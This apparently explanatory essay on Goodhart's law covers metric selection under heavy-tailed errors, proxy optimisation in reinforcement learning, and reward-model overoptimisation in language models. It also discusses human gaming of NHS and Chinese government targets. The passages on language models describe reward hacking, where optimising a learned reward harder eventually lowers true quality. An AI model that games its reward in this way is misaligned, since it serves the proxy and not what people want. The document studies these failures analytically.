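*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general rule for normal errors. The winning score grows roughly in proportion to √(2 ln N), where N is the number of options. The genuine share of that score is the square of the correlation between metric and welfare, however large N is. In the example, the correlation is 0.71, so about half of the score is genuine. If the errors were spread half as widely as the effects, the genuine share would be 80 per cent, and if they were spread twice as widely, it would be 20 per cent. An evaluator who knows the share can multiply every score by it to get an estimate of welfare that isn't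 inflated.

With independent normal errors, then, stronger selection leads only to the mildest kind of divergence, and welfare never stops rising.

### Errors with heavy tails

This result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. The tail of a distribution describes how quickly the chance of a value falls as the value gets larger. A normal error exceeds two standard deviations about once in 44 tries and four standard deviations about once in 32,000. In a power law, the chance falls by the same factor every time the size doubles, so very large values are much more common. Height has a thin tail and wealth has a heavy one, which is why many people are ten times as rich as the average person but nobody is ten times as tall.

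To see what a heavy tail does, suppose that half the policies in a large pool improve welfare by 1 and the other half do nothing. The government keeps only the policies that score above some threshold. The table gives the percentage of kept policies that are useful, for three kinds of error in the score. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1. For the exponential error, the chance of exceeding a given size falls by a factor of 2.7 with each extra point. For the power-law error, the chance of exceeding size x is 1/x^2.5, where x is at least 1.

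| Score needed | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 87 | 73 | 85 |
| 3 | 94 | 73 | 73 |
| 5 | 99 | 73 | 64 |
| 10 | over 99.9 | 73 | 57 |
| 100 | over 99.9 | 73 | 51 |

To score above 10, a useless policy needs an error above 10 and a useful one needs an error above 9. A normal error is about 15,000 times as likely to exceed 9 as to exceed 10, so nearly every policy that scores above 10 is useful. A power-law error is only 1.3 times as likely to exceed 9 as to exceed 10, so a score above 10 is weak evidence that a policy is useful.

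This example simplifies one that El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse, in which welfare is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. When the error is exponential, stronger selection raises welfare up to a point and then has no further effect. When the error follows a power law, welfare rises and then falls back to the average of the whole pool. They assume that the error is independent of welfare and has finite variance.

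When errors follow a power law, the metric and welfare also become negatively correlated among the top options, because a large error tends to overshoot the threshold it had to clear by an amount proportional to that threshold. In the example, useless policies need a larger error than useful ones to score above 10, so they overshoot by more. Among policies that score above 10, the useless ones average 16.7 and the useful ones average 16.

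A high overall correlation gives little protection against this. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for errors with a thick tail, a metric with a correlation of 0.99 can safely select the top 14 per cent, but no smaller group. Under their rule for normal errors, the same correlation would be enough to select the top one in about 50 billion.

The damage has a limit, however, as long as the error is independent of welfare. A better policy needs a smaller error to clear any given threshold, so it is at least as likely to clear it as a worse one. The policies that clear it are therefore at least as good on average as the pool they came from. A government that selects too strictly loses the benefit of selecting, but on average it does no worse than if it picked a policy at random. It can still do worse than by keeping its present policy, when that policy is better than most of the alternatives.

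Heavy tails in welfare itself have the opposite effect. If a few policies do vastly more good than the rest, a very high score may well come from one of them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when welfare and error both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. If welfare does, the correlation between the metric and welfare among the top options approaches 1, so the metric becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. If the error does, the correlation eventually turns negative, though this can require very strict selection. In one case they computed, it happened only when selection was restricted to about the top one in four million.

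### When the error depends on welfare

Independence is a strong assumption. A province in serious trouble may also keep unreliable statistics, so the largest errors in reported growth may occur in the provinces that are doing worst. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case of this kind. At every level of welfare the errors average zero and have the same spread, but huge errors are more common where welfare is lower. As selection gets stricter, the expected welfare of those selected falls without limit.

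In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, welfare can't go below zero, and large errors coincide with low welfare. As selection gets stricter, expected welfare falls to zero. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so an evaluator can't judge the danger from the tail's thickness alone.

Dependence does less harm if everything is normal. Let *a* be the variance of welfare, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is negative when the error tends to be low where welfare is high. Each extra point of score then goes with this much extra welfare:

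(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This rate is the same at every score, so if higher scores go with higher welfare among ordinary options, they also do among extreme ones. If the rate is negative, the metric was misleading from the start, and anyone who compared it with welfare would have noticed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest studying the tails of real metrics to find out which are dangerous to optimise. This would work if errors were independent of welfare, because the metric would then have a tail at least as heavy as the error's, and a metric without extreme values would be safe. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that welfare and the error can both have heavy tails even when the metric has no extreme values. For example, a policy might cause a famine among people the survey never reaches. Welfare would collapse while the score stayed ordinary, so the error, which is the difference between them,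 would be very large.

### Four causes of divergence

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four causes of the gap. Selecting on error, as in the health ministry's winning scheme, is the one they call *regressional*. They model it with normal noise, in which case the gap widens but welfare keeps rising. Regressional error makes welfare level off or fall only if the error has a heavy enough tail or depends on welfare in an unfavourable way.

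The *extremal* cause operates when selection leads to conditions unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the metric and welfare. In a country where many people go hungry, calories per head are a good indicator of health. If the government kept raising calories, health would at first improve more slowly than the metric, then stop improving, and eventually decline because of obesity. The extremal cause can therefore lead to all three grades of divergence. The formula may only ever have been an approximation that fitted the available data, or it may have been right within that range but fail beyond it because the world works differently there. Trading away other dimensions under a fixed resource limit can also take a society into conditions that nobody has observed.

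A *causal* failure happens when the government's own action breaks the link between the metric and welfare. Healthy people see doctors less often, so a low number of visits can indicate good health. If the government reduces visits by raising fees, the metric improves but nobody becomes healthier, and some people will get sicker because they go without treatment. Causal failures can also produce all three grades. They can happen even when the government is neither uncertain nor mistaken about the relationship, since it was real until the government acted on it. Sometimes the government instead acts on something that influences both the metric and welfare. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may both go up, but the correlation between them will probably fall, because the pupils no longer differ much in a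 skill that used to affect both. The metric then becomes less informative, though the outcome doesn't necessarily get worse.

The fourth cause, *adversarial*, involves other people with their own aims. A hospital that gets money for short waiting lists might take patients off the list without treating them. People can exploit any of the other three causes, so the adversarial cause can lead to any of the three grades.

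Several causes can operate at once. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user over 100 rounds. The user's tastes gradually shift towards what they have seen, and the metric underestimates how fast they shift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the program, the metric correlated at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. But the version that scored highest on the metric produced a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the simulation as suggestive, not compelling evidence about real systems.

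### Is choosing one dimension over-fitting?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) distinguish two errors that people tend to confuse when they talk about over-fitting. Estimation error arises because a model learns from a finite sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Misspecification means the objective is not what the designer wants, and it would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training.

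The ministry with 1,000 schemes can have either kind of error. Suppose first that all the error in its survey comes from sampling. If it interviews 100 times as many people, the standard deviation of the error falls from 1 to 0.1, and the winning scheme is worth about 3.2 instead of 2.3.

Now suppose that the survey measures income perfectly but leaves out company, and that welfare is the sum of the two. Both have a standard deviation of 1 across the schemes, and company tends to be half a point lower for every extra point of income. The scheme with the highest income scores 3.2 on income and -1.6 on company, so its welfare is 1.6. Interviewing more people about their income would not change this. Selecting on a metric that covered both would have picked a scheme with a welfare of 3.2.

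Choosing one dimension is misspecification, not over-fitting in the strict sense. It can be over-fitting in the broader sense, where gains on a metric fail to carry over to what it was meant to track. El-Mhamdi and Hoang reverse the relationship, treating over-fitting as an instance of Goodhart's law. This seems better, since the two problems share a structure but have different sources of error.

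A missing dimension doesn't always make the score too optimistic either. If company were unrelated to income, the scheme with the highest income would be worth 3.2 on average, which matches its score. The ministry would only miss out on a better scheme, since the best on both dimensions together would be worth 4.6. The formula for the normal case gives the same answer. Here the error is the missing company with its sign reversed, so *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and *c* is −1, and each point of score goes with exactly one point of welfare. Omitting a dimension does active harm only when raising the metric lowers that dimension, as happens when the two compete for resources.

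Treating the indicators as a sample of all the things that matter may not rescue the strict analogy. A government that uses one indicator would then have a sample of one, and adding indicators would be like collecting more data. But a larger sample is more accurate only if it doesn't systematically miss part of the population. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that training sets tend to contain whatever data were easiest to collect. The same is true of national statistics, and a tenth indicator of material living standards won't measure loneliness.

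The analogy correctly implies that later gains on the metric are worth less than early ones, and that the winner's score should be discounted more when the search covers more options. But it is misleading about remedies. A researcher can detect over-fitting by testing a model on new examples of the same kind, but a new survey of incomes would only confirm that incomes had risen. People also react to policy, while training examples stay the same as a model learns from them. Maier and colleagues use the term performativity for when a system changes the data it learns from.

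Large machine-learning models often over-fit less than middle-sized ones, which can also encourage false hope about very powerful optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar pattern in numerical calculations with a log-normal error, whose tail is thinner than a power law's but still heavy. As selection became stricter, welfare rose, fell, then rose again to a higher level than before. They could not prove the result and warn that the calculations may be unreliable. There is no comparable evidence that a government that pursues higher incomes hard enough will eventually give people more company too.

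### How often welfare falls in experiments

These results show what can happen, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) estimated how often it does in simple simulated worlds. In reinforcement learning, a program chooses actions that bring it reward. The researchers built small grids, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 states, and drew two reward functions at random for each. One was the true goal. They blended the two in different proportions to make proxies, some close to the true goal and others with little relation to it. They then increased the optimisation pressure in steps, from nearly random behaviour to behaviour that was almost the best possible for the proxy.

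The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. In the rest, optimising the proxy harder never reduced the true reward. The figure counts every fall from the peak, including small ones that left the true reward higher than at the start. It also depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards, so it doesn't estimate the chance that a growth target will harm a country. It does show that falls can be fairly common even when nobody chooses the proxy maliciously or builds an especially awkward environment.

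The explanation is geometric. Each way the program can behave corresponds to a point, whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and the reward increases steadily in that direction.

We can see the effect in two dimensions. A walker starts at the southwest corner of a field and wants to get as far east as possible, but she follows a faulty compass that points two steps north for every step east. A fence runs diagonally from a point 10 km east of that corner to a point 10 km north of it.

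At first the compass helps, and she reaches the fence 3.3 km east and 6.7 km north of where she started. She can't go through it, but she can still get further in the direction of the compass by following the fence north-west. This takes her back west, and she finishes at the northern end of the fence with none of her eastward progress left. If the compass had pointed one step north for every two steps east, she would have turned south-east at the fence and finished 10 km east of her starting point, at the best point in the field.

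The outcome therefore depends on the angle between the proxy and the goal and the shape of the limits. If the angle is less than 90 degrees and the program starts away from the boundary, the true reward will certainly rise at first. Each new boundary the program reaches forces it to change direction, and the true reward may then start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that a fall becomes more likely as optimisation continues and less likely when the proxy is close to the goal. They assume that the program roughly follows the steepest route up. Their argument also relies on limits to what the program can do, so it is closer to the fixed-resource model than to selection on error.

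### Language models and learned rewards

The best-known experiments on optimisation pressure involve language models. Developers often train these with a reward model, a second program that learns which answers people prefer from comparisons between answers. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when a language model is optimised more strongly for a reward model's score. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" model instead, both to supply the comparisons and to represent the true goal.

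As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the result, the gold reward first rose with the square root of the divergence, a measure of how far this training had moved the model's answers from its earlier ones, and then declined beyond a certain point. Karwowski and colleagues add that the decline was less marked when the reward model was larger or had more data.

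According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of this research, later work found a similar decline in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

Aouad and colleagues asked how far optimisation can safely go with a given amount of data. They had a large gold model label up to 300,000 pairs of answers and trained much smaller reward models on the labels. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. This formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results.

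The divergence that the data can support grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles it and raises the achievable gain by about 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues assume that the quality of each answer is an independent normal draw, and liken the whole process to choosing among such draws using noisy comparisons. This is close to the health ministry's problem with its pilot schemes.

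These experiments are closer to strict over-fitting than a growth target is, because the reward model learns from a limited sample of the gold model's preferences and more data helps. The gold model is itself a program, so the experiments can't measure how far either model departs from what people want. They are good evidence that strong selection on an estimated goal eventually backfires, but much weaker evidence about the effect of leaving a dimension unrecorded.

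### When limited ability makes a poor metric useful

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the goal contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. Their theorem concerns goals that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. They use two robots to show that the danger comes from competence. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world into something that suits nobody.

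The theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information about people's preferences that the agent's goal must contain to keep expected welfare above a safety threshold. This minimum is 1/*p* multiplied by a number that grows as the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal get worse. Here *p* is the average chance that a capable agent would succeed if it tried to bring about the outcome that is easiest to reach. If the safety threshold is 0.5, expected welfare under an arbitrary goal is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, the size of a small photograph. The requirement becomes hopeless only with much more extreme numbers, which Marklund and colleagues think are realistic for an agent in a complex environment, where describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes and the agent might need a list of millions or billions of alternatives.

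Marklund and colleagues centrally assume that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so learning that one outcome is good tells the agent nothing about very similar outcomes. This is unrealistic for social welfare, since a society almost identical to a good one is very probably good. They partly address the problem by grouping similar outcomes that have the same value, and argue that the requirement would still be very large, but leave a fuller treatment to later work. The agent must also know its environment and find the best possible plan, which no finance ministry can do.

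A companion result, called Goldilocks' Law, is more relevant to governments. For any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy that contains no more than that amount and still improves on uninformed behaviour, provided the optimisation pressure is low enough. The agent has to stay close to a harmless starting policy and move only slightly towards what the proxy favours. The theorem also requires that some of the equally promising starting policies are actually better than others, so that a little information can help the agent choose between them. A ministry that uses national income to choose among a few sensible budgets, all similar to last year's, is in roughly this position. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy and amount of pressure exist, without identifying either.

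Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find the right amount of optimisation in advance, because locating the point where welfare starts to fall would require knowing the error, and hence the true goal, which nobody can write down. This is a convincing objection to calculating a stopping point, though an evaluator might still notice a fall after it begins. Maier and colleagues then infer that harm under continued optimisation is a plausible default, at least for general-purpose AI systems. That inference goes further than the mathematics, because the theorems on heavy tails cover a few families of distributions, and not knowing which one applies is no reason to expect the worst. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of AI risk, is more cautious about what follows from Manheim and Garrabrant's four causes. It concludes that they don't make every proxy harmful or mean that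 stronger optimisation always lowers welfare, because the effect depends on the metric, the available options and the environment.

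## How people shift effort toward what is measured

In most of the examples so far, a government chose among policies, but many targets apply to people, who change their behaviour in response. When a hospital manager's job depends on a waiting time, the manager changes what the hospital does, and waiting times may then no longer be related to patients' health in the way they were before.

Economists analyse such cases as a relationship between a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who decides how to do it. In the standard model, the agent had a single task, and the main drawback of paying by results was that luck made the agent's income risky. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks that compete for attention. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure and reward part of the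 work.

### One worker, two tasks, one count

Take a nurse who sees new patients and also looks after existing ones. Her clinic can count the new patients but has no way of measuring how well she looks after the others. The model then runs as follows:

1. The nurse decides how much effort to put into each task. Effort has a personal cost, although people may enjoy their work up to a point.
2. Her effort benefits the clinic's patients. It also produces a measured result, which is her effort on new patients plus luck.
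3. The clinic pays her a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of the measured result.
4. Knowing the bonus, she chooses the efforts that suit her best. She puts more into a task until another hour costs her as much as it earns.
5. The clinic anticipates her choice and sets the bonus that gives the largest total gain, which is the benefit to patients minus her cost of effort and the cost of the risk she bears. The fixed wage only divides this gain between them.

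Suppose that without a bonus she would spend four hours a day on each task, because she finds that much work rewarding. Let *m* be her hours with new patients, which the clinic measures, and *u* her hours with existing ones. Her personal cost is

½(m − 4)² + ½(u − 4)² + ½(m − 4)(u − 4)

Because of the last term, spending more time on one task makes an extra hour on the other more tiring. With a bonus of α per hour, her best choice is m = 4 + 4α/3 and u = 4 − 2α/3. We can ignore luck for now. An hour with new patients is worth 3 points, and the last three columns give the total gain for different values of an hour with existing patients.

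| Bonus | Hours with new patients | Hours with existing patients | Gain if an existing-patient hour is worth 0 | Worth 3 | Worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 24 | **36** |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 16.5 | **25.5** | 34.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | **18** | 24 | 30 |

If care for existing patients had no value, the clinic should pay her a bonus equal to the full value of each hour she spends with new patients. If an hour with either group is worth 3, the best bonus is half that value, or 1.5 per hour. If an hour with existing patients is worth 6 and an hour with new patients is still worth 3, the best bonus is zero. A bonus of 3 would then make her work two hours longer for no net benefit, because new patients would gain 12 points and existing patients would lose 12.

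Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula for the bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value of another hour on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured one. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much more tiring one task becomes when the agent does more of the other. r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the luck in the measure. For the nurse, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1, C₁₂ is ½ and there is no luck, so the formula reduces to B₁ − B₂/2. If rσ² were 4/3, the bonus would be half that amount.

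The best bonus depends heavily on the sign of C₁₂. If seeing new patients made it easier to look after existing ones, so that C₁₂ was −½, the best bonus with an hour on either task worth 3 would be 4.5 instead of 1.5. A strong incentive on one dimension is therefore a good idea when work on that dimension makes work on the others easier.

The nurse in this example never abandons her existing patients, whereas the ministry in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model drove every unmeasured dimension to its minimum. The nurse dislikes neglecting patients, and dislikes it more the more she neglects them. An organisation with conscientious staff can therefore survive a badly chosen target for some time.

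### When the best bonus is zero

Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result concerns a homeowner and a builder. The owner can easily tell whether the builder finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. The result assumes that an hour spent on finishing on time is as tiring as an hour spent on attention to detail, that the builder is content to work some hours for a fixed fee, and that a house built without any attention to detail is worthless.

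Under a fixed fee, the builder doesn't care how working hours are split between speed and detail, and will split them as the owner asks. With a bonus for punctuality, however small, an hour spent on speed always earns more than an hour spent on detail, so the builder neglects detail entirely and the house is worthless. A penalty for punctuality would be no better than a fixed fee, because the builder would put no effort into finishing on time and would work fewer hours. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk and the owner measures punctuality perfectly.

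This conclusion depends on all three assumptions. If the builder would do nothing for a fixed fee, the owner has to offer some incentive. If the unmeasured task is useful but not essential, or doesn't compete for the same time and attention, a moderate bonus is usually better than none. In this model, splitting the job can also help, with one nurse seeing new patients for a bonus and another looking after existing ones for a fixed wage.

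Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits some patterns in business. Fast-food chains own about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchise the rest. Franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit reward for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that franchisees own an asset whose value depends on upkeep and reputation, so they have a reason not to sacrifice these for this month's sales. A salaried manager with a large sales bonus would have no such reason. Contracts for commercial buildings often reward timely completion, while contracts for home improvements rarely do. This also fits the model, because commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily. But Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that home designs often change during the work, which would make a deadline hard to enforce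 anyway.

### Manipulating the number

When the nurse moves her hours to new patients, she sees more of them, and the clinic's count is accurate. She could also raise the count by recording an existing patient as a new one. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat this kind of manipulation as another activity that a bonus encourages. If manipulation uses up time or money, the employer should lower the bonus until the extra genuine work balances the resources lost.

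An evaluator has to look at the tasks outside the target to detect a shift of effort, and check the count itself, for example by asking patients, to detect manipulation. The two often occur together, and a government that finds false figures may wrongly conclude that nothing real has changed.

### Coming to care about the number

In both cases the nurse still wants what she wanted before, and changes her behaviour because of the bonus. She might instead begin to judge her own work by the number of new patients she sees. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how a person with rich or half-formed values encounters a simplified version of them, often a metric, which then dominates their thinking. The paper's opening example is a couple who wore step counters on a European holiday and turned down the opera because it meant too few steps.

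People can use a simple number as a guide without value capture. Someone who wants to be healthy can count steps for a few months, consider whether they feel better, and drop the counter if they don't. It becomes value capture when they stop considering whether they feel better. Their stated values may not change. An academic can still say her aim is understanding while judging each of her papers by its citations.

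Groups can be captured by a metric too. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the Human Development Index, which the UN first published with a long explanation of how much it simplified. Governments largely ignored the explanation and became very keen to raise their rank, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. The simplest version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict no response without a bonus, unless prestige counts as one.

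Nguyen objects to value capture because people flourish when they can adjust their aims to fit what they learn from experience. When he took up rock climbing, he was miserable trying to master ever harder grades, but happy once he began to climb for the elegance of the movement. An institution's metric can't be adjusted in this way, because it has to mean the same thing in every office. He illustrates this with the hide, an old English measure of the land needed to support a family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, so it recorded what mattered to the people living there. But only someone with local knowledge could apply it, so a distant official needs a standard unit such as the acre. A person who adopts an institution's metric unchanged therefore ends up with an aim designed for record-keeping, even if they chose it freely and it serves the institution well.

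Nguyen doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong, since a clear goal motivates people and spares them much painful reflection. He considers it well documented and relies most on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began to rank the schools, applicants thought about what they wanted from a legal education, and some schools specialised in helping poor communities. Afterwards, most applicants wanted the highest-ranked school that would take them, and most of the schools dropped their special missions. Nguyen accepts that the schools and some of the students were responding to incentives, because donors and employers read the rankings. It is hard to tell from applicants' online posts how many of the other students had really changed their values.

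The main objection is that simple metrics allow people to act together. Nguyen largely agrees. He thinks a shared target is worth using to cut carbon emissions or raise vaccination rates, and he proposes a "value federalism" in which people set some values at large scale, some locally and some for themselves. But he also shows that a shared target can leave out things people value even when they choose it themselves. When his university's humanities departments united against budget cuts, they agreed to seek 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent rise in the representation of people of colour. Many of them also cared about creative work, but they left it out because nobody could think of a way to track it.

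Simple metrics also help people hold officials to account. In *Naming & Shaming*, Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009) describe improving accountability as a central objective of recent public-sector reforms, which have relied heavily on observable measures of performance. Without published waiting times, a patient who has waited a year can't show that the hospital down the road has shorter waits. Manheim adds that complicated metrics may motivate people less, because people have to understand a metric before they can respond to it.

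These are good reasons to publish metrics, but they don't require anyone to internalise the metrics. A manager can be accountable for waiting times and still believe that other things matter. It is less clear whether managers can maintain that belief for years. Nguyen has met many people who started wearing a step counter for their health and later realised they had forgotten why.

Value capture also makes welfare harder to judge. If welfare consists of satisfied preferences, people who have come to want a higher score are better off when they get one. The same problem arises with people who have stopped wanting what they cannot have.

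### Waiting times in the English health service

Britain's National Health Service treats patients free of charge and rations much of its care by making them wait. In 2000 the government began an aggressive campaign to shorten waits in England. According to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, the maximum wait for planned hospital treatment fell in steps from 18 months in 2000 to 18 weeks in 2008. From 2001, in a system critics called "targets and terror", the government also published a star rating for each health organisation, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers of poorly rated organisations were more likely to lose their jobs.

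In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) combined the official figures with the findings of auditors and inspectors. They could also compare England with the other countries of the United Kingdom, which did not use star ratings.

| Target | Reported improvement | What checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments deal with patients within four hours | Share over four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | For 2004–05, official figures had 96% within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported this |
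| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Lowest rates rose from about 40% in 1999–2000 to nearly 70% in 2002–03 | A third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to under eight minutes |
| No patient waits over 12 months for planned admission | Almost none did by March 2003, against 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland | Nine hospital organisations had wrongly adjusted waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 records |

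The ambulance target had existed since 1996, but response times improved sharply only after the target became important for the star ratings, so the pressure evidently mattered more than the target itself. Some of the manipulation was crude. Hospitals that had to move emergency patients from trolleys to beds within 12 hours put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances for new emergencies.

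The most serious documented harm came from shifting effort away from work that wasn't measured. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. According to the hospital's incident forms, 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and this is probably an undercount. This harm could have occurred even if the hospital's figures for new patients were accurate.

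Bevan and Hood conclude that a significant minority of organisations manipulated the system, from 7 to 33 per cent in the studies they cite. They could not say how much of the reported improvement was genuine, or how much care outside the targets had deteriorated. Nobody had audited the figures systematically, and Bevan and Hood suggest that ministers may have preferred not to investigate.

Later research partly settled this. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared the change in England with the change in Scotland over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally. According to a summary by OHE (2016), a health-economics research institute, the policy cut the share of patients who waited more than six months by about six or seven percentage points. A follow-up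 study found no loss of quality as measured by deaths and readmissions. The improvement in waiting times was therefore probably real, and the target probably caused it, without measurable harm on the other dimensions the researchers checked. However, data on deaths and readmissions would not show whether someone had gone blind while waiting for a follow-up appointment.

*The Asymmetric Effects of Waiting Time Targets in Health Care* (Dimakou, Dimakou and Basso, 2015) looked at the whole range of waits in each hospital. It found that some hospitals treated everyone faster, while others shortened the longest waits by making some patients with short waits wait longer. A maximum-wait target doesn't distinguish between these responses, although they affect welfare differently, especially if the patients made to wait longer are the most urgent.

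### A target that saved lives

The best evidence concerns the four-hour target for emergency departments. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* explains that the version introduced in 2004 required hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98 per cent (later 95 per cent) of patients within four hours of arrival. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) estimated the effects of the four-hour target by studying how patients bunched at the deadline. The number of patients leaving should vary smoothly with time since arrival, but under the target unusually many left just before four hours. The paper estimated the smooth pattern expected without the target and compared it with what happened. The target shortened affected patients' waits by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively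 and admitted more of them, which suggests that the deadline distorted some medical decisions. Yet mortality among the affected patients fell by 14 per cent.

The proportional fall in deaths was smaller over a full year. IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* puts the chance of dying within a year of the visit at 8.7 per cent with the target and 9 per cent without it, which implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. Each healthy year of life gained cost between £20,000 and £30,000, about what the health service normally accepts when deciding which treatments to fund.

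The target therefore improved a dimension that it didn't measure. Mortality fell more in patient groups whose waits fell more, but not in those whose admissions rose more, which suggests that shorter waits saved the lives. The researchers concede in a VoxEU column that this comparison doesn't establish cause, but other research makes the explanation plausible. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* reports that a study of more than five million patients in England found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival. That study was observational, so sicker patients or more crowded hospitals could account for part of the link.

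Bevan and Hood listed the cluster of departures from emergency departments at four hours among the signs of gaming, while Gruber and colleagues used the same cluster to measure a benefit. A peak just inside a deadline shows that people responded to it, but not whether they worked faster or altered the recorded times. Inspectors had direct evidence that ambulance times were altered, but the fall in deaths in emergency departments is hard to explain by record-keeping.

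In the multitask model's terms, work on the measured task helped the unmeasured one. Someone having a heart attack benefits from being seen quickly, so a hospital that improves speed will usually improve survival too. The eye clinic's target did harm because follow-up appointments for glaucoma compete with new patients for the same doctors. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, suggest that targets may also work where people widely agree that performance needs to improve. English waits were notoriously long, so hospitals may have been able to shorten them a lot before sacrificing anything important.

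### Output and growth targets

Soviet planners used output targets on a much larger scale. Bevan and Hood credit the system with industrialising a backward economy from the 1930s, but also describe three kinds of gaming that persisted throughout. Because planners based next year's target on this year's output, a sensible factory director exceeded the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25. Uniform targets gave the best producers a reason to let their performance fall towards the standard. Factories also neglected quality, which planners found hard to measure. There was no comparable Soviet economy without targets, so we can't separate the effect of the targets from that of central planning in general.

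China offers better evidence on growth itself. *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) followed the careers of provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that those whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose office. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) disputes this for the party's upper ranks, where it found that connections, education and tax collection helped people rise but growth did not. The size of the reward for growth is therefore uncertain, and may be larger at lower levels of government.

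If officials were sacrificing clean air for growth, adding air quality to their targets should slow growth. Chen, Li and Lu (2018), in *Career Concerns and Multitasking Local Bureaucrats*, studied what happened when the central government began to judge local officials on sulphur dioxide emissions as well as growth. Emissions and economic growth both fell in the cities most affected by the change. This suggests that the earlier emphasis on growth had made the air dirtier, although the study measured the effect of adding the emissions target, not of introducing the growth target.

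The new environmental targets also had gaps. *Water Pollution Progress at Borders* (Kahn, Li and Zhao, 2015) examines a reform that tied officials' promotion partly to water quality where rivers cross provincial boundaries. The pollutants covered by the reform declined there, but heavy metals, which it left out, did not. The target caused no visible harm in this case.

In 2004, China's government began setting each province a ceiling for accidental deaths, including those at work and on the roads, and officials could be denied promotion if their province exceeded it. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found that provinces reported totals just below the ceiling far more often than totals just above it. Safety measures can't plausibly control deaths that precisely, so the pattern suggests manipulation, though deaths may also have fallen.

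Officials also seem to have inflated growth figures. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) re-estimated output from tax records and other data that local governments could less easily alter. They concluded that official figures overstated national growth by about 1.7 percentage points a year between 2008 and 2016. Local governments supply much of the underlying data and gain from meeting growth targets, so this incentive is a likely cause, but the study was designed mainly to measure the error, not to isolate its cause.

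### Engagement on social media

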